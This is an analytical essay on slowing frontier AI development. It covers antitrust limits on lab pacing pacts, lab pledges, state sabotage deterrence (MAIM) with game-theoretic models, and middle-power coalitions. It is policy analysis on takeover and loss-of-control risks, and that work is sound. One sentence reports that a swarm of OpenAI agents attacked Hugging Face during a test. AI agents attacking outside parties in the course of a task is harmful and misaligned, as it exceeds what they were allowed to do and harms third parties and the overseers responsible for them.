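A joint slowdown is difficult because it resembles a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the American law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal without looking at their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

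A court could treat a pact between labs to develop AI more slowly as an agreement to restrict output, and a safety argument would then be unlikely to save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's claim that price competition among its members would endanger the public. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would view labs very differently if they jointly invested in safety research while each set its own timetable. The statutes that protect joint research cover only part of what a pact to slow development would need. European law is no more lenient, since Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, though it exempts some that benefit consumers.

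In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by early October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said publicly that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

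Officials were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports milder comments from Stanley Woodward, the acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department, who offered to meet any lab with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. It helps labs warn each other about a jailbreak or a stolen password, but it does not clearly cover the pace of development or the timing of releases, which labs would have to agree on to slow down.

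Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because advocates of every other worthy cause would then want the same treatment. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

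Private lawsuits are a more immediate risk. On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim the companies agreed to slow down, largely through public statements on a single day, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). To win, they will have to show an agreement, because competitors who each decide alone to do the same thing normally break no law.

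A conditional pledge is the most useful device for getting labs to slow down, because it removes the fear of acting alone, but it also carries the most legal risk. "We will slow down if you do" is an offer, and a rival that accepts it may have made an illegal agreement under antitrust law. A lab can legally slow down by itself, but it would lose ground to its rivals. It can also lobby with them, because American courts generally protect joint requests for legislation even when the legislation would restrict competition. A cautious lawyer will therefore steer a worried lab toward asking the government for rules.

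### Who has offered to pay first

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published rules for handling dangerous models, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version then dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The contest model offers some support for this condition. With two followers, the leader loses 5.6 by giving up a unit of strength and a follower loses 13.9, so the leading lab loses least from restraint. But a lab that decides for itself whether its lead is significant can usually point to a close rival and conclude that it isn't.

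In June Anthropic also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is a fair objection to any pledge that requires unanimity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that in July the leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs in the class action allege a conspiracy dating from that statement.

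On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading lab gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
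2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to the Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, replied "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. OpenAI matched the only step Anthropic had already taken, which is also the one that slows a lab down least.

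According to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, OpenAI put off going public that year while it continued its safety work, so it did bear one burden of its own.

Meta was the main dissenter. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied a few days later that the industry had no need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns. That delay does suggest that a lab can hold back a model without a pact, but delaying one model is a much smaller sacrifice than developing every later one more slowly. Meta did sign the White House accord of September 29, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and unenforceable.

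On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced more steps that Anthropic would take alone and asked Congress for a law. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

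The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Each lab would have to prove that its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there was no new law or real enforcement.

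### Which steps bind the lab in front

| Step | What it costs a leading lab now | Who can call it off |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only with a significant lead (February) | Nothing, unless the lab decides that its lead is significant | The lab |
| Outside evaluators (September) | Some secrecy and staff time | The lab |
| White House accord (September) | Little | Each signatory |
| Six-week delay (November) | Part of its lead | The lab |
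| 14-day wait (November) | Two weeks of each new model's help with capability research | The lab |
| 60- to 90-day wait by law (proposed) | Nothing until Congress acts | Congress |
| Shared limits on superhuman AI (proposed) | Nothing until somebody imposes them | Nobody yet |

Only the evaluators, the six-week delay and the 14-day wait currently burden a leading lab, and it can end all of them whenever it likes. The proposals that would make a lab's commitments binding all require a government to act first. Unlike rising states, labs are subject to governments, and Congress could bind every American lab at once, which would also address the complaint that a lab that restrains itself alone loses its lead.

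The delay is the most burdensome of the voluntary steps. Amodei called it substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay equals nearly half its lead. Anthropic would lose less than that, since smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, a year at that pace would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before.

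Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because no outsider saw the original date. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on October 26, five weeks before the essay presented the delay as a safety measure. The blog concedes that this disclosure makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences.

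Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days alone but wants a law that makes everyone wait 60 to 90, four to six times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits restraint, though it may partly reflect caution about an untried rule, since Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment. A universal wait would probably set the leader back most, because its models are likely to be the most useful for building their successors.

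Evaluators matter mainly because they could make it possible to check the other promises. METR's finding about Anthropic's speed was unflattering to a company calling for a slowdown, and outsiders would not otherwise have known it. But evaluators can only report what they see. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, because they also have trade secrets to protect.

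### Whose interests restraint serves

A lab that calls for restraint usually stands to gain from it. Restraint gives a trailing lab time to catch up. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI the same year. A leading lab gains if the rules keep its rivals behind it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because small labs cannot absorb the fixed cost of compliance as big ones can. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the incumbents of shaping the rules to suit themselves. According to Tom's Hardware, *China Daily* made a similar complaint, that the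 founding members had written the rules before deciding whom to invite.

The contest model supports the critics on one point. A joint slowdown leaves every lab's chance of winning the same and lets all of them spend less. This is why safety advocates think it feasible, and it is also why cartels form. The proposal alone therefore doesn't show whether its proponents want safety or less competitive pressure.

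The details of Amodei's proposal are better evidence. A lab that mainly wanted shelter from competition would ask for a federal law that overrode stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits for companies that complied. Amodei instead wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that obey them to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Sacks's objection about fixed costs is strongest for requirements that apply to small custom models, and much weaker for a waiting period on models that only a few companies can afford to train.

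Anthropic also accepted some burdens before any law required them, though not all of them were for the public good. Better protection against theft guards Anthropic's own lead as well as the rest of the world, just as a squadron of fighters in Kent protected Britain before it protected France. Investors did not seem to mind. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared, eleven days after it went public in the largest share sale on record. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

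Amodei's belief that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable" is harder to assess. He argues partly that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, but that reason would no longer apply if they stopped too. Thezvi asks whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, he refuses to stop alone because he fears that others would continue, and an enforceable agreement could remove that fear. If not, he opposes a full stop for reasons that no agreement with rivals could change.

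Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. That decision will be a small test of the company's sincerity, because starting on time would be the easiest way to protect its lead.

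## Preventive sabotage of a leading AI project when several states could act

Governments, unlike rival labs, can disable a leading AI project before it succeeds, either secretly or by open attack. The usual argument for such preventive action is that the leader may otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it lasting power to impose its will on all others.

### Could AI give one state such a lead?

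*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) sets a very high bar, requiring that the leader can get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely. In the 1990s the United States had by far the strongest armed forces in the world, but it could not have dictated terms to Russia, which could have destroyed American cities in retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set two conditions. AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence.

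A sudden leap is most likely if AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) call this an intelligence recursion and imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if research sped up only tenfold overall, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Wildeford and Delaney (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) doubt such a gap will open. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and think Chinese spies could very likely steal a leading American model.

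The political scientist James Fearon disputes the nuclear condition in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays. He argues that even very advanced AI could not guarantee a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence, since the attacker could never test its plan and the defender could add decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If a state has 300 warheads and the leader has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it has only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.98% chance for each warhead. This calculation is not conclusive, because one blow against the command system might disable many warheads at once, but it shows how little room for error there is.

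A lasting decisive advantage is therefore doubtful. A lesser lead, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance", is easier to imagine, and it would leave nuclear deterrence intact. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that a state may attack because it fears a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming strike, even if no such strike is possible.

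### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that rivals deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

One argument for expecting sabotage is that a state could dominate its rivals if it built superintelligence and controlled it, or destroy them if it lost control. On this view, the rivals will sabotage the project rather than wait, because their survival is at stake either way. Large AI projects are hard to hide and very hard to protect. A government that understands this will expect to lose its project, and so will not bid for dominance.

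The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate, but under MAIM the threatened state acts before it is attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI powers are already in this situation. They want governments to make it safer by agreeing on a ladder of responses from spying to open attack, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. They see the stand-off as a temporary way to gain time for verifiable agreements.

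Most of this debate concerns two states. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. Buck-passing hardly arises between two superpowers because, as Waltz argued, neither has anyone else to rely on. But Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and several states might hold that belief. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja 2025), a reply to critics, suggests that Russia might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work.

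Domination by the leading state threatens mainly its adversaries, while loss of control over AI threatens every state. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion, in which AI systems autonomously develop better AI, to alarm even the leader's allies. More states would then want the project stopped, so each would have more others it could leave the job to.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention a partial precedent. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, would act himself or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites, and the Americans discouraged it. Either state could have attacked, but each sounded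 out the other and neither acted. Buck-passing only partly explains this, because both also feared a war with China and some American analysts thought a Chinese bomb would change little.

### Leaving the sabotage to somebody else

Suppose *n* states could each stop an AI project for good. The project will succeed at an unpredictable moment, *T* years away on average, and its success would cost each of them *L*. The state that stops it loses *c*, mostly through the leader's retaliation. A state that waits for a short time risks losing *L* instead of *c*, but it saves *c* if another state acts first. Balancing the two, as in the waiting game described earlier, gives the chance that the project succeeds before anybody stops it:

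1 / (1 + *n*(*L* − *c*) / ((*n* − 1)*c*))

With *L* = 100 and *c* = 30, a lone state would act at once, but the project would succeed 18% of the time if two states could act, 22% with three, 26% with five and 28% with ten. Most of the increase comes from adding a second state. If the leader convinced everyone that its retaliation would cost the saboteur 60, the project would succeed half the time with three states.

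*T* does not appear in the formula. If the project moves twice as fast, waiting is twice as dangerous, and the states act twice as quickly. Faster progress therefore does not by itself make buck-passing worse, but it does leave less time to notice the project. Suppose three states remain unaware of it for its first three months:

| Average time to success | Succeeds while nobody knows | Succeeds before anybody stops it |
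|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12% | 31% |
| 6 months | 39% | 53% |
| 1 month | 95% | 96% |

Two essays in the collection disagree about speed for other reasons. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a fast and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that haste makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. In this example, Kreps's advice works only if the race is open.

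Partial secrecy may not protect a project. Suppose that each of three states makes a single decision, with the same *L* and *c*. The project survives 16% of the time whether all three know about it or each has only a 60% chance of noticing it, because a state that does notice it can rely less on the others and so is more likely to act. Secrecy helps only when each state's chance of noticing is below 45%. At 20%, the project survives about half the time.

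A state can also notice a project without being alarmed by it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, predicts that China will track American projects closely, partly because American security is too weak to prevent it. It also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

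Free-riding depends largely on the leader knowing whom to punish. Suppose that 24 of the saboteur's loss of 30 is retaliation and 6 is effort. If the leader cannot tell which of the three states acted and divides the same retaliation equally among them, each loses 8 whether or not it took part. A state that acts then loses only 6 more than one that stands by while another acts, and the chance that nobody acts drops from 16% to 2%. Anonymity largely removes buck-passing, but it also means that a state that has misjudged the danger loses little by sabotaging the project.

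### When the most alarmed state acts

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this opposite danger in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose any one of several people can take a step that affects them all, and each judges independently whether it would do good. The step happens if the most optimistic person favours it, even if the average judgement is against it. The more people there are, the more likely one of them is to err badly enough to take a harmful step. In the case of sabotage, the state that acts will be the one that most overestimates the danger of the AI project or most underestimates the risk of war.

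One model can represent both problems. Suppose sabotage brings the same net gain or loss to every state capable of it, after allowing for the greater risk of war, and the saboteur loses a further 30. The table compares a true net gain of 50 with a true net loss of 10. Where states' estimates of this value differ, about two thirds of them fall within 40 of the truth. Each state trusts its own estimate and acts if that estimate, multiplied by the probability that no other state will act, is more than 30. In the last column, states ignore the possibility that another might act, so each acts if its estimate is more than 30.

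| Able states | Gain of 50, all know it | Gain of 50, estimates differ | Loss of 10, estimates differ | Loss of 10, estimates differ, others ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 69% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 64% | 70% | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 54% | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 47% | 71% | 38% | 58% |
| 10 | 43% | 73% | 46% | 82% |

The percentages give the chance that at least one state sabotages the project. When sabotage is worthwhile and every state knows it, that chance falls as the number of states grows. When sabotage is a mistake and estimates differ, additional states make it more likely. Buck-passing helps in this case, because with ten states it cuts the chance of mistaken sabotage from 82% to 46%. When sabotage is worthwhile but estimates differ, the number of states has little effect.

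Too little action is therefore more likely than too much if the states able to act agree about the danger, the saboteur bears a large burden that it cannot shift to others, and everyone can see the project's progress. Too much action is more likely if judgements vary widely, the saboteur can hide or expects little retaliation, and the main harm, a greater risk of war, falls on everyone. Both conclusions apply only if one state can carry out the sabotage alone. If sabotage needs several states, the most alarmed one cannot succeed by itself, and the usual obstacle is the fear of acting without support.

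Judgements about superintelligence vary far more than judgements about tanks on a border, which makes too much action more likely. Attacking a nuclear power is enormously dangerous, which makes too little action more likely. States therefore seem likely to leave open attacks on the leader's data centres to others, whereas covert interference seems more prone to the unilateralist's curse.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their evidence and defer to the group's judgement. If nine other states watch the same project and do nothing, the tenth ought to consider whether it has misjudged the project, although the nine may only be passing the buck.

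Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981 resembles the unilateralist's curse. Israel was the most alarmed of the states that could have carried it out, and the United Nations Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then put much more effort into a secret weapons programme. Whether the bombing was a mistake is still disputed. This is a difficulty for the idea of the curse, because a lone actor may have judged better than everyone else.

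### What the critics dispute

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that rivals can see enough for MAIM to work. Governments can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model, apparently built far more cheaply than its American rivals built theirs. Progress may also be too fast for spies to report in time, and it is spread across many labs. Spying to monitor a rival also raises tension, because it looks the same as spying to overtake it.

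Arnold warns that the United States might miss a real breakthrough, or might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. When more states are watching, a missed breakthrough becomes less likely but a false alarm becomes more likely. If five states each have a 40% chance of missing a real project, all five will miss it only 1% of the time. But if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 23%.

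David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He finds the red line too vague, too late and too hard to monitor. A rival could approach it in steps so small that none would justify an attack. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect to obtain them by threatening sabotage, and that threat requires a red line that the threatening state can already monitor.

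Abecassis also thinks that sabotage would only delay a project, which is a weak threat against a state that hopes for world dominance. In exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both carried on more slowly. If sabotage only delays a project, the threatened states have to repeat it, and each time any of them can leave the attempt to another. Repetition may also make burden-sharing easier, since players in repeated volunteer's dilemmas often learn to take turns.

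Wildeford and Delaney argue that the leading state can deter sabotage. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney add that most governments now regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous, whereas MAIM would require them to see training a frontier model as close to an act of war.

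Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these problems come from racing for superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They say most forecasts give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to react. Red lines need not be exact to deter. Washington has never said precisely how it would respond to a cyberattack that brought down the American power grid, yet nobody has carried one out. Even if sabotage only delays a project, a leader that expects it must divert money from research to protection.

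They also argue that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor knowing who carried out an attack, since states act before a rival can use its AI. This is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM is a poor copy of nuclear deterrence, but not to the objection that a saboteur would still face the leader's retaliation. Blaming the race for the danger of false alarms does not help either, because a policy of attacking on suspicion makes false alarms more harmful.

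Their best argument is that a voluntary halt would probably collapse without a way to detect and stop cheating, while the threat of sabotage might push rivals towards inspections. Abecassis accepts that states will not do nothing, but he wants deterrence to start much earlier, when advanced chips are made or very large amounts of computing power are assembled. Those steps are easier to see, so a red line there would reduce both false alarms and missed projects, though states would forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI. Threatened states can also withhold chips or materials, which is less risky than an attack.

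### How likely an attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out the factors that push states towards preventive war and applies them to three scenarios. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

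The theory of buck-passing would predict their second finding, though they may have other reasons for it. A state that holds a monopoly keeps most of the benefit of defending it and has nobody to leave the job to, whereas several states would share the benefit of preventing one. The holder would also know from experience what such AI can do, while the others would be guessing. The history of nuclear weapons is a reason not to push this argument too far. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, although even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes.

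Katzke and Futerman are more pessimistic. They argue that a race invites attack if governments know that superintelligence would bring decisive military superiority. A state could race safely only if its adversaries did not understand the stakes, if it could keep the project secret, or if its adversaries thought they could win the race themselves. The last exception may describe China and the United States for now. It matches the contest between labs, in which a follower with a good chance of winning would rather speed up its own work than slow the leader down.

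Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a state might risk nuclear war over a rival's AI, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, especially if the AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also see reasons why a state might not. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless computing. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

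The low estimate is easier to defend for open war than for covert sabotage. Most of the reasons for thinking war unlikely concern nuclear retaliation, which is a much weaker deterrent to interference that a government can deny.

### Restraint by the leader

The leader can also try to reduce the others' fear, though this poses an extreme form of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest explore how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could.

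A leader cannot show that its aims are peaceful just by making sacrifices, because an aggressive leader would make any sacrifice that a peaceful one would. Suppose the leader faces a 20% chance of an attack in which it would lose 50. A peaceful leader would give up as much as 10 to remove that risk. A leader that secretly hopes to gain another 100 by dominating its rivals would give up as much as 30, since an attack would also destroy that hope.

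With a better promise, the leader loses something only if it breaks its word. Public pledges work this way, since a government that broke one would damage its reputation, but reputation may matter little to a state that no longer needs anyone's goodwill. Patell and Guest see more potential in having the leader hand over assets that it gets back only if it keeps its promise. In the example, the leader would have to stand to lose more than 100, and if AI made it vastly richer, even a huge deposit might seem small to it.

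The strongest assurance would be to make domination impossible, for instance by building AI that refuses to help with it or lacks the necessary abilities. But nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that no secret system existed and that the permitted systems had not helped invent other weapons. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining weaker measures. The United States could hold regular talks with its rivals and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules for how its AI systems should behave.

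They concede that none of this would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. But real rivals are uncertain whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it and what it would do with it. A rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise has to hold only until the rival catches up. A modest reduction in fear may then be enough to prevent an attack.

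When several states could act, the leader has to reassure the most alarmed one. In the example with three able states, where sabotage would harm everybody, the chance of a mistaken attack was 30%. Lowering every state's estimate of the gain from sabotage by 20 would cut that chance to 16%. Halving the disagreement among the estimates, without lowering them on average, would cut it to 6%. Letting rivals see enough to reach similar judgements may therefore help more than general assurances of goodwill. But if openness led them all to conclude that the project was dangerous, the problem of who should stop it would return.

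Other proposals aim to make attack less useful or less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers an alternative to MAIM that replaces threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. A state that could survive coming second would have less reason to attack the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want AI projects to stay vulnerable, and a rival could easily see a better-protected American AI industry as preparation for a bid for dominance.

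## Coalitions of middle powers and chip suppliers

Few governments could sabotage a leading AI project, but nearly all would lose if one country gained a decisive strategic advantage. Those that would lose include the middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China that have some economic, military or supply-chain leverage, such as Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea. For most middle powers, the rising power is probably the United States. Patell and Guest think a small American lead in AI could compound into a much larger one.

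No middle power trains models that rival the best American ones. If Canada alone stopped buying American AI, American development would barely slow and Canada would fall behind. A middle power therefore has little reason to act until it is confident that enough others will. This is the threshold problem again, and the main obstacle is fear of acting alone.

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could each make new American AI chips scarce by cutting off supplies to the United States, although existing data centres would keep running. Advanced AI chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. They also depend on Taiwanese factories, Japanese materials and memory that comes mostly from South Korea.

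One supplier would be enough to restrain the United States, so the suppliers face a volunteer's dilemma. The volunteer would bear an unusually heavy burden because all four suppliers rely on American protection. If American retaliation would hurt a supplier more than an American lead would, it won't act even if it is certain that nobody else will. Such a supplier already has the power to act, so it needs a coalition mainly to share the retaliation.

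### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

In late 2025, researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which middle powers could start without either superpower. They argue that, by default, a middle power will ally itself with a superpower and hope that its protector still respects its sovereignty after winning the race. Such bandwagoning offers the middle power very little security.

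| Clause | Problem it tries to repair | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement starts only when members have 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Fear of acting alone | It counts size, not control of chips |
| Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of their AI services | Free-riding by outsiders | It hurts members more while the group is small |
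| Penalties rise in steps, up to full economic isolation, as an outsider crosses agreed red lines | Members leaving punishment to each other | Members must agree that somebody has crossed a line |
| All members impose each penalty together | Retaliation against one member | The target still chooses whom to hit |
| Members may treat the most dangerous AI research as an armed attack and claim self-defence | Legal doubts about acting first | One strike may be enough, so each member can wait for another |

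The starting condition is a conditional pledge, like the one that made the North Atlantic Treaty easier to sign. A government can join early, show others that it is willing, and bear almost none of the burden until the group has some power.

At current exchange rates, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce about 30% of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. To meet the population condition, they would have to recruit India or several other large countries. The European Union and India alone could barely meet both conditions. That coalition would include ASML but none of the factories that make the leading AI chips.

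The trade clause resembles the Montreal Protocol, which made it expensive to stay out. But the Protocol could take effect only after countries with two thirds of the world's consumption of the banned chemicals had ratified it. Suppose trade in AI goods is worth 100 to a country that can trade with everybody, and that the country loses this value in proportion to the markets it gives up.

| Members' share of the AI trade | A member keeps | An outsider keeps |
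|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 70 | 30 |

The clause gives countries a reason to stay out when the coalition's share is 20%, and a reason to join only when it is above 50%. To grow from 20% to 50%, the coalition would have to persuade governments that the danger is real. A coalition that included the chip suppliers would start with a far larger share of this trade than its GDP suggests, so their membership would help more than adding India's population.

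The proposal is meant to lead to a situation in which each superpower could badly damage the other by joining the coalition, and both eventually join. The proposal acknowledges that this depends on timing. A superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may accept even complete economic isolation for a while, because it expects superintelligence to make up for all its losses.

### Why members might leave one at a time

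Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* praises the proposal for its honesty about what coercing the United States would take, but rejects it as an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps". Leicht thinks each member would gain too much by defecting, and that governments with very different politics would never agree to it.

The United States could break up the coalition by threatening its members one at a time. Suppose ten countries have joined, the coalition needs five to work, and each country gains 10 if it does. The United States can inflict harm of 30 in total. If it spread the harm evenly, each member would lose 3 and stay. Instead it announces that it will aim all 30 at Germany, or at Japan if Germany leaves, and so on down a list. Germany leaves, because it would lose 30 by staying and might still gain 10 from the others' efforts. Japan then faces the same choice, and the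 coalition falls below five members without the United States having to punish anybody.

The clause on acting together does not prevent this, since the United States chooses which member to retaliate against. A promise to compensate that member could prevent it. If all ten members shared Germany's loss equally, each would lose 3 and gain 10, so the threat would achieve nothing. But each member would prefer that the others pay the compensation.

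Governments already worry about offending Washington over much smaller matters. At a February 2026 summit on military AI, about a third of attending countries agreed to a declaration on the use of AI in war, but the United States and China did not. Waldersee reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that uncertainty about relations with Washington made some of the others hesitate to sign.

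Leicht also doubts the gentler approach of using access to the European market to regulate foreign AI companies. He argues that such rules worked best when officials could negotiate them quietly, and that AI is now too prominent for that. Any developer that finds a European rule burdensome can enlist the American government against it. He thinks middle powers should instead work on defences against misuse and on making sure their own economies gain from AI.

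He accepts that countries in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage. He calls using it "economically suicidal", but says they might do so anyway if the next few years go badly enough. So he is predicting that middle powers will act only when desperate, much as Mearsheimer expected of threatened great powers.

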